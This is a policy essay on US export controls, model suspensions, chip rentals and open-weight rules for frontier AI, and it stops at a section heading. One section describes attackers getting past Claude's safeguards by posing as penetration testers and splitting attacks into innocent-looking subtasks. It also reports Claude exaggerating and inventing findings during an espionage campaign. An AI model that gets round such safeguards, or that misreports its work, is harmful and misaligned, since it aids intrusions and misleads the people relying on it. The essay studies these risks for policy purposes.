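The abilities Chinese models lack may help show whether they were distilled from American ones. Distillation can copy only what the source model outputs, and the public versions of the best American models block most exploit work. A heavily distilled model should therefore be good at coding but weak at exploits. Moonshot's Kimi K3 roughly fit that description in July. The US government's science adviser had accused Moonshot of distillation, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that the model's weak exploit scores fit the accusation. But American models had become good at exploits only that spring, so the scores could also mean that Moonshot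 was a few months behind.

GLM-5.3 is harder to explain by distillation, because Zhipu got close to Mythos Preview at building exploits even though Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Zhipu may have had an unidentified source, or it may have used answers from American models to improve its model's general coding and then trained the hacking ability itself. The simplest reading is that distillation shortens the lag but isn't the only thing that closes it. If so, stopping distillation would slow adversaries down by an unknown amount.

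The June order could hardly have gained any of that time, because it removed two models for 18 days, and Chinese developers with disguised accounts could keep querying every other American model.

### Unauthorised access to hosted models

Someone who gets into a restricted model without permission can use the same model as approved users, with no lag. This access lasts only until the developer notices, and it reaches far fewer people than published weights do.

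Outsiders have gained access to the restricted Mythos model at least once. Tom's Hardware reports that they used information from a data breach to reach it in April, but does not link them to China. The reported Chinese access in June is still only a suspicion, based on what one person told Semafor, and Anthropic says it blocks its products inside China.

The findings on distillation make the suspicion more plausible. An organisation that runs fraudulent accounts in bulk to collect training data could use a few of them for hacking instead. Those accounts would still be subject to the classifiers on a public product such as Fable 5, but a Mythos 5 partner's account would not. A single compromised partner might therefore be more useful to an intelligence service than thousands of fake customers.

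An intruder using a partner's account could get access without waiting for Chinese developers to catch up, so this route gave officials the best reason to act quickly. It also has the least public evidence. A government that wanted to stop it would look mainly at how partners protect their accounts, since the intruder would already look like a permitted user.

### Smuggled chips and rented computing

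An attacker needs very little computing power, as the low costs in AISI's and Lee's tests show. Smuggled and rented chips matter because they help Chinese developers to train the models that attackers later download, and to serve those models to many people.

Estimates of smuggling are rough. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That estimate is now two years out of date.

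Chip rentals are even harder to count, because the chips never enter China. American Action Forum described Chinese organisations using cloud services to access restricted chips, and the new BIS rule on large rentals has had little time to change that.

About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Even if smuggled chips missing from that count doubled China's share, the US would still have more than three times as much. Chips in Malaysia that a Chinese firm rents would presumably count as Malaysian, so Chinese developers can use more computing power than China's 10% share.

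Chinese developers have stayed three to eight months behind American ones with perhaps a seventh of America's computing power. A follower needs less computing power than a leader because it can read published research, see which approaches succeeded, and train on the outputs of the leader's models. The gap therefore doesn't prove that chip controls don't work, though opponents of the controls can take it that way. Its size alone can't show whether Chinese developers would have caught up without the controls or whether the gap would be the same.

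### When a delay helps defenders

A control can lengthen defenders' head start, but it may also shut out some of the defenders who would have used the extra time. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff.

Suppose a new model appears and defenders use it to find and fix flaws. Without a control, attackers get an equivalent after L0 months. With a control they get it after L1 months, but only a share s of defenders' fixing capacity keeps access to the model. If all the defenders together fix r flaws a month, then by the time attackers catch up they have fixed r × L0 flaws without the control and s × r × L1 with it. The rate r appears on both sides and cancels out. The control leaves fewer unfixed flaws when attackers catch up only if

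**s × L1 > L0.**

Suppose adversaries get equivalent tools after 4 months without the control (L0) and after 6 months with it (L1). If defenders with half of the fixing capacity keep access (s = 0.5), they can do the equivalent of 3 months' work at full capacity, compared with 4 without the control, so the control makes things worse. If those with 80% of the capacity keep access (s = 0.8), they can do 4.8 months' work, so the control helps. The break-even share is L0 divided by L1, or two-thirds.

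The measured cyber lags suggest that L0 is between four and seven months. L1 is harder to estimate because nobody has measured how much longer attackers would wait under a given control. Anyone who says that model controls help or hurt security on balance is guessing at that number.

The June shutdown is an exception, because its length limits the delay. Keeping a model offline for 18 days can hardly hold attackers back by more than about 18 days, and defenders lost the same 18 days of work with Fable 5. On this calculation, the shutdown could at best have delayed attackers as much as defenders. Even that would have required each day of the shutdown to set Chinese developers back a full day, which is very unlikely because they could still learn from every other American model.

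The inequality depends on three assumptions:

1. Defenders fix flaws at a steady rate.
2. Attackers do no damage before they catch up.
3. Excluded defenders have no other tools.

None of them is quite true.

### If fixing is not steady

A volunteer maintainer with a year's backlog of reported flaws can lose access to the model and keep fixing flaws at the same speed. The effective value of s is then close to 1, regardless of the licence rules, and almost any delay to attackers helps.

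A fix also protects nobody until users install it, and Lee's Firefox test shows what an attacker can do in the meantime. If installation takes two months, fixes that developers write in the last two months before attackers catch up come too late. Without the control, 2 of the 4 months of work count. With it, 4 of the 6 months count, so a share of 0.5 gives 2, the same as without the control, and a share of 0.8 gives 3.2. Slow installation favours the control because it wastes a larger part of a short head start than of a long one.

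Other complications work against the control. The formula treats fixing capacity as one pool, but a bank with access often can't repair a hospital's software. Suppose each defender looks after its own systems and, with the model, fixes 20% of its remaining flaws every month, so that progress slows as the easy ones run out. After 4 months without a control, defenders have fixed about 59% of all flaws. With the control, defenders of 80% of systems keep access and fix about 74% of their flaws in 6 months, while the excluded fifth fix none. The average is again about 59%, so a control that looked clearly useful under steady fixing now achieves nothing on average.

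Who should keep access depends partly on which software needs fixing. A hundred large organisations may have much of the world's capacity to fix shared software such as browsers and operating systems, but they have very little of the capacity to fix a regional hospital's own programs.

### If attackers don't wait

Attackers use whatever tools they have. The South Korean bank breaches happened before any downloadable model had matched Mythos 5, and the PHP2Shell attacks began four days before the patches came out.

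With s = 0.8, defenders under the control have fixed a fifth fewer flaws at every point in the first four months, and attackers with weaker tools can exploit some of the flaws that remain. If attacks with weaker tools cause most of the damage, the control may do more harm in those months than it prevents later.

The formula also leaves out the benefit of delaying attackers. It counts the flaws that remain when attackers catch up, which happens two months later with the control than without it. At the end of month 6, fewer flaws would remain without the control, because defenders would have done 6 months' work instead of 4.8, but attackers would already have had the strong model for two months. The control therefore leaves more flaws open but gives attackers with the strong model less time to look for them, and it works best when the new model is much more dangerous than the tools attackers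 already have.

### If excluded defenders have other tools

Defenders who lose access to the best model can usually still use another one. Suppose a share of 0.5 keeps full access and the excluded defenders work at half speed with a substitute. Together they have 0.75 of full capacity, so they get 4.5 months' work done under the control, compared with 4 months' without it. In this example, the control leaves defenders better off if the substitute lets excluded defenders work at just over a third of full speed.

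Defenders in June probably had much better substitutes than that. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 with safeguards off scored about 70% as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and beat it on the other main cyber test, a set of hacking puzzles. Neither test measures repair, and the public version of GPT-5.5 has safeguards that may block some defensive work, so these scores are only a rough guide to how useful it was to defenders.

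Open-weight models have since widened the choice. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to Zhipu, GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. This is the company's own count, and it could shrink considerably once maintainers check the findings. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used open-weight models to fend off an attack. However, a bank or government department may not trust a model from China.

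Good substitutes for the restricted model aren't enough to justify the control, because attackers can use them too. If another public model is nearly as good, withholding the best one barely slows attackers down. Suppose excluded defenders can work at 90% of full speed, but the control delays attackers only from 4 months to 4.2. With s = 0.5, defenders complete 3.99 months' work under the control, compared with 4 without it, so the control makes almost no difference.

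A control can therefore do much good or harm only while a model is well ahead of everything else. In June, Mythos 5 was that far ahead at writing exploits, but Fable 5 with its safeguards working was not. The period is short, since Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. Each new closed model starts another such period.

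## The case for restricting foreign access to the strongest models

A restriction does the most good while a model is well ahead of its rivals, and in June officials thought Mythos 5 was. The best argument for acting on that belief has four premises:

1. Some models can carry out attacks that few people could manage themselves.
2. The safeguards on those models will sometimes fail.
3. A single failure may do great harm that is hard to reverse.
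4. A government can act faster than a company with a product to sell.

If all four assumptions are true, the government should limit access until the developer has shown that the safeguards hold. This argument applies to domestic users as well as foreign ones. Justifying a rule based on nationality also requires assuming either that foreign users are the main danger or that a rule about foreigners is the only one the government can impose quickly.

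Sacks made the administration's case in public. Dilyn Loveless, an export-control lawyer outside government, calls it "persuasive" in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On this reading, a fast and sweeping suspension is the cautious choice because officials stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. Loveless leaves open how serious a flaw must be to justify a recall.

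People who want much stricter limits on AI were more hesitant, according to reactions Zvi Mowshowitz collected in the newsletter thezvi. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who favours an international treaty to stop AI from advancing, couldn't tell whether the order would turn out well or badly. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took it as proof that governments can act without warning. Both saw some value in the precedent, but neither defended a nationality rule.

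### Attacks that few people could carry out

The most striking claim for the first premise comes from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. TechSpot, citing The Economist, reports that Senator Mark Warner, who doubted the order, disclosed Rudd's statement that Mythos had broken into classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". Rudd is well placed to judge, but the remark reached the public third-hand, and its weight depends on how much access the model had at the start and whether anyone was trying to stop it.

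James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), thinks officials overstated the risk. He counts at least four other countries that match or nearly match the US in hacking ability, and notes that China has announced two or three programmes that find vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos. In his view, the American advantage comes from the skill of US forces rather than their tools.

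That is a good objection to a control aimed at Chinese intelligence, but a weaker one to a control aimed at attackers without a state's resources, who are involved in much of the recorded misuse.

### Recorded misuse of hosted American models

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

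The operators chose the targets, and Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, and writing and testing an exploit. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. Claude later used stolen passwords to move through networks, copied databases and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service. It also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything.

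Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The main hacking cases were:

| Attacker | What Claude did | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian-speaking spies, linked to the group known as Midnight Blizzard | Ran phishing campaigns, extracted stolen data, and rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and Europe |
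| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | Searched security products for unknown flaws, wrote exploits and scouted government networks | About 50 organisations targeted |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Hunted for exposed passwords and keys, took over cloud accounts and copied data | About 200 customers of one software company lost data |
| Russian-speaking criminals | Probed AI companies for keys to their models | About 30 companies attacked in four days |
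| One French-speaking activist | Helped develop an exploit for an undocumented WordPress flaw | At least four websites breached |

In July, Microsoft had described the Russian group's method of infecting hotel Wi-Fi guests, which partly corroborates that case. Otherwise the evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which sees only how its own models are used and picked its most notable cases. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). We can't tell from this evidence what share of all attacks involves a hosted American model.

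The cases do weaken the open letter's argument about substitutes. Attackers could have downloaded an open-weight model and worked in private, yet some stole other people's access to Claude, evidently thinking it was worth the effort and the risk of detection.

However, the hackers in the 2026 cases all used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which the June order left online. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models, and the only misuse of those models in the report was one case of distillation. This is modest evidence that Fable 5's safeguards worked, because the model was on sale for only about two months of the period and monitoring can miss misuse. If the order was meant to stop attacks already happening, this is stronger evidence that it targeted the wrong models.

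The cases also suggest a different version of the first premise, in which the danger is that AI lets one person or a few people do the work of a skilled team. Such a team could have carried out most of these attacks without AI. The 2025 group relied mainly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, which Claude coordinated. Restricting the model that writes the best exploits does little about this danger, because weaker models can already coordinate ordinary tools.

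### Safeguards that sometimes fail

The 2025 operators got past Claude's training by pretending to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic noticed only after the activity had gone on for some time.

Anthropic accepts the second premise and suspects that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. It planned to make jailbreaks either narrow or very difficult to find, then use monitoring to catch anyone who succeeded.

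But if every model has some jailbreak, then "limit access until the safeguards hold" could keep every strong model off the market permanently, as Anthropic objected in June. Mowshowitz wrote that officials might have been asking Anthropic either to fix one particular jailbreak, which it could do, perhaps within days, or to guarantee that no similar jailbreak would ever turn up, which nobody could do.

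The administration settled for something close to the first demand when it accepted Anthropic's new classifier, and even that took 18 days. A workable rule would have to set in advance how much effort a jailbreak should take, with a higher bar for more capable models. For example, it could require that a skilled team fail to get the model to develop exploits within a set number of hours. The second premise supports a rule like that, but not recalling a model whenever someone finds a jailbreak.

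### Harm that is hard to reverse

The best reason to suspend foreign access before the evidence is complete is that a government can lift a suspension in a day, but nobody can take back a database stolen while it waits.

One case in Anthropic's 2026 report shows how little time defenders may have to respond. A ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In other cases, a Russian group copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency, and a French-speaking activist planted malicious code in a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back.

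In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) lists offensive cyber operations among four risks that are plausible in the near term and could cause harm that is "severe, difficult to reverse". The others are biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up such dangers. Lewis disagrees. He points out that controls on missiles and chemical weapons rest on real examples of what those weapons do, and says nothing comparable exists for AI.

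The misuse cases are partial evidence against his view because the victims and the stolen records are real, but the harm fell far short of a catastrophe. In one case, the attackers wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the 26 gigabytes they had taken, which is serious for the victim but an ordinary sum for extortion.

The size of the potential harm also isn't enough to justify a restriction, because only the harm that the restricted model adds should count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving a model online for a month carries a 2% chance of a $5 billion attack, for an expected loss of $100 million. If attackers could have used another model to do the same thing three times out of four, this model adds only $25 million to the expected loss. Shutting it down for that month does more harm than good if the shutdown costs its users more than $25 million.

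### Speed, and an order without reasons

The government acted quickly in June, when both models were offline about a day after Amazon's finding reached the White House. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the Chinese campaign. A company also loses money when it withdraws a product, so it has a reason to see a warning as minor. A senior official suggested to Fox Business that Anthropic had done so.

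Anthropic was banning individual attackers' accounts as it found them, while everyone else kept working. The Commerce Department can't see a hosted model's traffic, so it can't pick out an attacker among the customers and can only order the company to shut people out. The government is faster at withdrawing a whole product, but that is useful only when the problem is the product itself rather than particular users.

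In moving quickly, the government also explained little. A source at Anthropic told Axios that when the government called on 12 June, it cited a "national security threat" and gave no further details. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that Lutnick did not explain in his letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. If the government's real concern was a Chinese intruder, Anthropic needed to know whose account to close. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Semafor could not establish which organisation had reached Mythos, or how.

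Officials may reply that Anthropic knew more than it admits. One official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. Officials may also have had intelligence they couldn't reveal without exposing a source. Lewis accepts that such evidence might exist but thinks the government should have released some of it. Officials could at least have briefed a few Anthropic staff with security clearances, since the company had already tested the model with the government.

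### Nationality as a filter

A nationality rule makes access a little harder for foreign intelligence officers. But it is a poor test of intent, because it excludes foreigners who have legitimate uses for the models and admits citizens who plan to misuse them.

Restricting foreign access blocks a very large number of harmless people. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people used Fable 5, and its study covered 832 banned accounts. Even if there were a thousand times as many malicious accounts, they would be well under 1% of users.

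It also misses many attackers, because they don't use accounts in their own names. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Anyone checking the nationality behind those keys would have found the legitimate owner's. Chinese developers already get around Anthropic's block on users in China. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes operators affiliated with Alibaba who used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, at a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

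A nationality rule cuts off foreign employees whom AI developers have already vetted. Yo Shavit of OpenAI warned that researchers there on visas should plan for losing access to internal models. Dave Kasten, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, feared that they would join foreign laboratories instead. He cited Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who built up China's missile programme after the US deported him in 1955. Losing even a few leading researchers could strengthen the rivals that the rule is meant to hold back.

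A narrower restriction is easier to defend. Mythos 5 had few safeguards, and perhaps 160 organisations were approved to use it, so officials could have examined each one and asked Anthropic to cut off any they distrusted, as they did with the South Korean firm. They would then judge each customer by its identity and security, as under vetted access, and treat citizenship as one fact among several.

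### What allies learned

Lifting the controls didn't return foreign customers to their position before 12 June, because they now knew there could be another suspension. This weakens the argument that a suspension is useful because a government can reverse it.

Michael Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, compares American control of AI to China's control of magnets and Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz. Froman is president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. He thinks foreigners must now choose between American models they could lose at any time and weaker models that are either built at home or open source and mostly Chinese. Washington wants its allies to build on American technology, which he thinks conflicts with withholding the best of it. Some countries may prefer independence even with worse models.

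Lewis calls doubts about American reliability "justified". He says European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers, and he expects them to end up with China, not Europe. Open-weight models are appealing partly because no government can suddenly withdraw them.

Neither writer gives figures for customers who have left, and both wrote within weeks of the order. Mowshowitz noted that customers would benefit from switching to a European model only if it were substantially better than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which stayed available throughout. A foreign bank might reasonably keep using American models and hold an open-weight one in reserve, as Stamos expected companies to do.

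Still, some of the harm to alliances is also harm to security. An allied government that moves its defensive work to Chinese models may have weaker tools and a new dependence on Beijing. It may also be less willing to help enforce American chip controls, which depend on cooperation from other countries. The 18-day order probably did limited damage of this kind, but a second unexplained order would do more, because allies could no longer treat the first as a mistake.

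### A legal power to block releases

Most of these objections concern how officials used the power, not whether they should have it. Anthropic itself wants the government to have this power. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei's June essay covered models already on sale as well as new ones, and held that releases "should be blocked or reversed" if they do not meet high safety standards.

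Among the options Anthropic's framework gives lawmakers is letting an agency act if a developer skipped the required tests, used an unsuitable evaluator or denied the evaluator enough time and access. The agency could also act if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working. Penalties would range from fines to limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court, with temporary orders available in emergencies, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk.

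That last option would suit developers better than the public. If an evaluator missed a dangerous jailbreak and someone else found it a week after release, the agency might have to wait for a new evaluation before acting. The emergency court order is a better safeguard because it lets officials act quickly but requires them to justify their action soon afterwards.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a weaker proposal from OpenAI, under which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. The main deterrent would be legal liability for severe harm. Liability works poorly when a foreign spy uses a model, since the victims may never learn which model it was.

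Members of Congress from both parties have gone further. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal evaluation of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and fines of $1 million for each day a developer operated one without clearance (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order developers to shut down or slow dangerous models (Politico, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Lieu's main concern was AI systems that "go rogue", a danger unrelated to a user's nationality. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) adds that the bill calls for a graduated response, with options short of a full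 shutdown.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The Secretary would have to:

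- warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent;
- describe the source of the risk, any fix that would remove it, and the conditions for lifting the order;
- hold a hearing if the developer asks for one, show it the information behind the order, and prove the case;
- end a provisional order within 45 days, or replace it with a final one that lasts 90 days and needs fresh findings for each renewal.

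These rules would have addressed Anthropic's main complaint by requiring Lutnick to say what was wrong and how to fix it. On the published evidence, he would also have struggled to show that Amazon's jailbreak could have caused a billion dollars of damage.

The bill would have left some problems unsolved. Courts could review a final order but not a provisional one, except on constitutional claims, so an 18-day shutdown could begin and end before a judge looked at the evidence. The Secretary could still restrict "categories of persons", which might include foreigners. The bill would be the only way to limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick cited a different reason, diversion to foreign intelligence, and a future Secretary might cite it to use export controls again.

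The emergency power also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Anthropic's framework suggests a threshold of 10^25 and warns that dangerous models may need less computing power over time. If that happens, a model could be good enough at hacking to worry the NSA and still fall outside the law.

Congress has been slow to act on this. Saxena reported on 17 September 2026 that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

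## The case for tightening controls on computing power and open weights

The June order needed to distinguish dangerous foreigners from harmless ones but could not. Some people who agree that strong models are dangerous would therefore apply controls earlier, to the chips and rented computing that rivals need to build such models and run them at scale.

The head-start calculation favours this approach. A chip control leaves almost all defenders with the models they already use, so s, the share of fixing capacity that keeps access, stays close to 1. When s is that high, even a short delay to attackers is a gain.

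A rough formula gives a sense of how long the delay might be. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor g each year, and a control cuts a rival's computing by a factor k. A rival that can only wait for methods to improve then reaches that ability later by

**12 × ln k ÷ ln g months.**

If g is 4 and the control halves the rival's computing (k = 2), the delay is six months. If the control removes only a fifth (k = 1.25), the delay is just under two months. Faster progress shortens the delay, so with g = 10, halving the rival's computing delays it by less than four months. These inputs are invented. A real rival would also copy published methods, distil other models or drop its less important projects, so the true delay is probably shorter.

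### People who want chip controls and opposed the order

Anthropic is the clearest example. Dario Amodei argued for strict chip controls in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, and his company objected to the June order the night it arrived. Anthropic gains commercially from both positions, since chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors and the order took away its product. But the two positions are consistent, as the head-start calculation shows.

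In August 2025, Senator Mark Warner joined other Democratic senators in urging President Trump not to sell advanced AI chips to China. He later questioned the order and criticised the process behind it.

The Biden administration drew a similar line when it was tightening the chip rules, restricting what left the country but mostly not what foreign employees in the United States could access. A former member of the administration said in a June ChinaTalk discussion that it generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed-export controls because it worried about the effect on American business.

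### What the November 2026 rule does

BIS issued an interim final rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Its main provision requires exporters to get a licence for advanced AI chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that rents "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists cyber-espionage and "targeted cyber-disruption" among the reasons for the rule. The bureau will review applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban these rentals outright.

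The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that this considerably narrows BIS's old position on rented computing but does not overturn it.

The requirement also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips, Morrison Foerster explains. An operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster across sites that work as one. Operators that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

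"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and it takes roughly 760 H200s to reach the threshold.

At 40% of peak speed, 760 H200s would take about a year to complete a training run of 10^25 operations and more than ten years for one of 10^26. Proposals for regulating frontier models use these two sizes, so the threshold is low enough to obstruct frontier training. It restricts smaller jobs much less. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 chips to run experiments or adapt an existing model for hacking, and could rent another 700 from an unconnected operator.

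The second provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Officials can now examine a buyer before the chips leave, which is much easier than tracing the chips afterwards. Smugglers can route chips through a country that isn't listed, although the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

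Companies headquartered in the United States don't need this second licence if they submit monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption lets American cloud providers keep receiving chips in the five countries. The rental provision still applies to them, so an American company in Malaysia needs a licence to receive chips for a large Chinese customer.

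The third provision covers foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) already required foundries to check their customers and to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule removes some ways of doing so when the designer, or its parent company, is based somewhere that needs a licence for AI chips. This will make such chips harder to order for Chinese designers using a subsidiary in Singapore, but also for genuinely Singaporean designers. The change has little effect on chips that Chinese foundries make at home for Chinese designers.

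### What the rule leaves open

A chip that stays in the United States is not an export, even if a Chinese company uses it. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that both the Biden and Trump administrations have let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in American data centres. American investigators can reach the operators of those data centres more easily than they can reach an operator in Johor, Malaysia, but the computing power is just as useful for training a model.

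BIS also still accepts applications to sell H200-class chips directly to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include sufficient supply in the United States, independent testing there, and safeguards on customers and remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that reopening these sales while Congress moved to restrict rentals sent "mixed signals" about American aims. The November rule makes that inconsistency worse. If the concern is that Chinese developers will train better models, a chip in Shanghai is at least as worrying as one they rent in Malaysia, because an operator can switch off the rented chip.

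The rental provision exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products to show shoppers or posts to show social media users. BIS considers these systems less of a threat. However, the chips that run them can also train a language model, and an inspector could tell the two uses apart only by seeing what the chips were doing.

### Open weights before and after publication

Chip controls are meant to delay the next strong model, while controls on open weights are meant to stop its developer from publishing it. Controls on weights must apply before publication, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Khawam looks for chokepoints for this reason.

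While only one company holds a model's weights, a government can make it test the model, apply for a licence or keep the weights private, and knows whom to penalise for disobeying. Once the weights are published, anyone may have a copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can get past a released model's safeguards by training it further. A government can then act only on things around the model, such as the hardware that runs it at scale, the companies that host it, and the chips its developer needs for its next model.

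In January 2025, US officials decided not to control the publication of open weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes BIS as writing that the benefits of publishing them without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" left BIS room to change its mind, and open models have since become far better at hacking.

American courts might strike down a rule that requires a licence to publish model weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that these courts consistently treat computer code as protected speech, which makes it very hard for a government to block publication in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is less certain that weights count as speech but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system.

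Such a licence would also mainly bind American developers, whose best open models trail the Chinese ones. Michael Schiffer warned in Just Security in August 2026 that curbing American open weights would favour Chinese models. An earlier Just Security essay, *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, objected that export controls would end open access and stifle American developers. These are good objections at present, because an attacker who can download Kimi K3.1 Pro loses nothing when a weaker American model stays private. They would be much less persuasive if an American company planned to publish a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

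Washington has fewer options with Chinese developers. In September Lawfare described two measures the administration was reportedly weighing. One would put Moonshot on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The other, an executive order, would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

Khawam's point about chokepoints helps to distinguish listing Moonshot from imposing hosting liability. Listing Moonshot could restrict the supplies it needs for its next model. Hosting liability would mostly affect law-abiding Americans, including security teams that use Chinese models to check code, while an attacker could download the same weights from a server abroad. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Nvidia has a direct interest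 because anyone who runs an open model needs chips.

Some proposals are milder. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban "a terrible idea" but would require developers of both open and closed models to reduce foreseeable risks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) prioritizes keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. The first proposal is hard to enforce against a company in Beijing that doesn't need American customers.

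The Chinese government could stop a release far more easily. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. A serious attack on Chinese banks with a Chinese model might lead Beijing to restrict releases sooner than any American control would.

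### Lost sales and influence

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that chip controls give away a market that American companies should win. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* quotes him comparing the chip industry with American telecommunications companies, which he says government policy drove out of most of the world. He calls conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

Huang made these remarks in April 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued against selling AI chips to China. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Huang gave no hint in the first half of the interview that Nvidia was anything but an ordinary hardware business. Their main disagreement is over whether AI chips are ordinary hardware. If they are, market share matters most and a foreign customer who depends on Nvidia is an asset. But a few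 months' delay may justify losing a sale if chips are the scarce input for models that can break into networks.

The November rule has already cost the industry money. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled by early December, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia reportedly told partners to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. Some of this business may come back once BIS grants licences.

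The loss of influence is harder to measure. According to an essay in Lawfare, Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 shortly after the June order by promising borderless access, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Rio's model shows that a public body in Brazil already had a Chinese alternative to build on five months before Washington made Brazilian buyers wait for licences. The order can't have caused Rio to build the model, though, because the city must have started it before the order.

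### A spur to Chinese chipmakers

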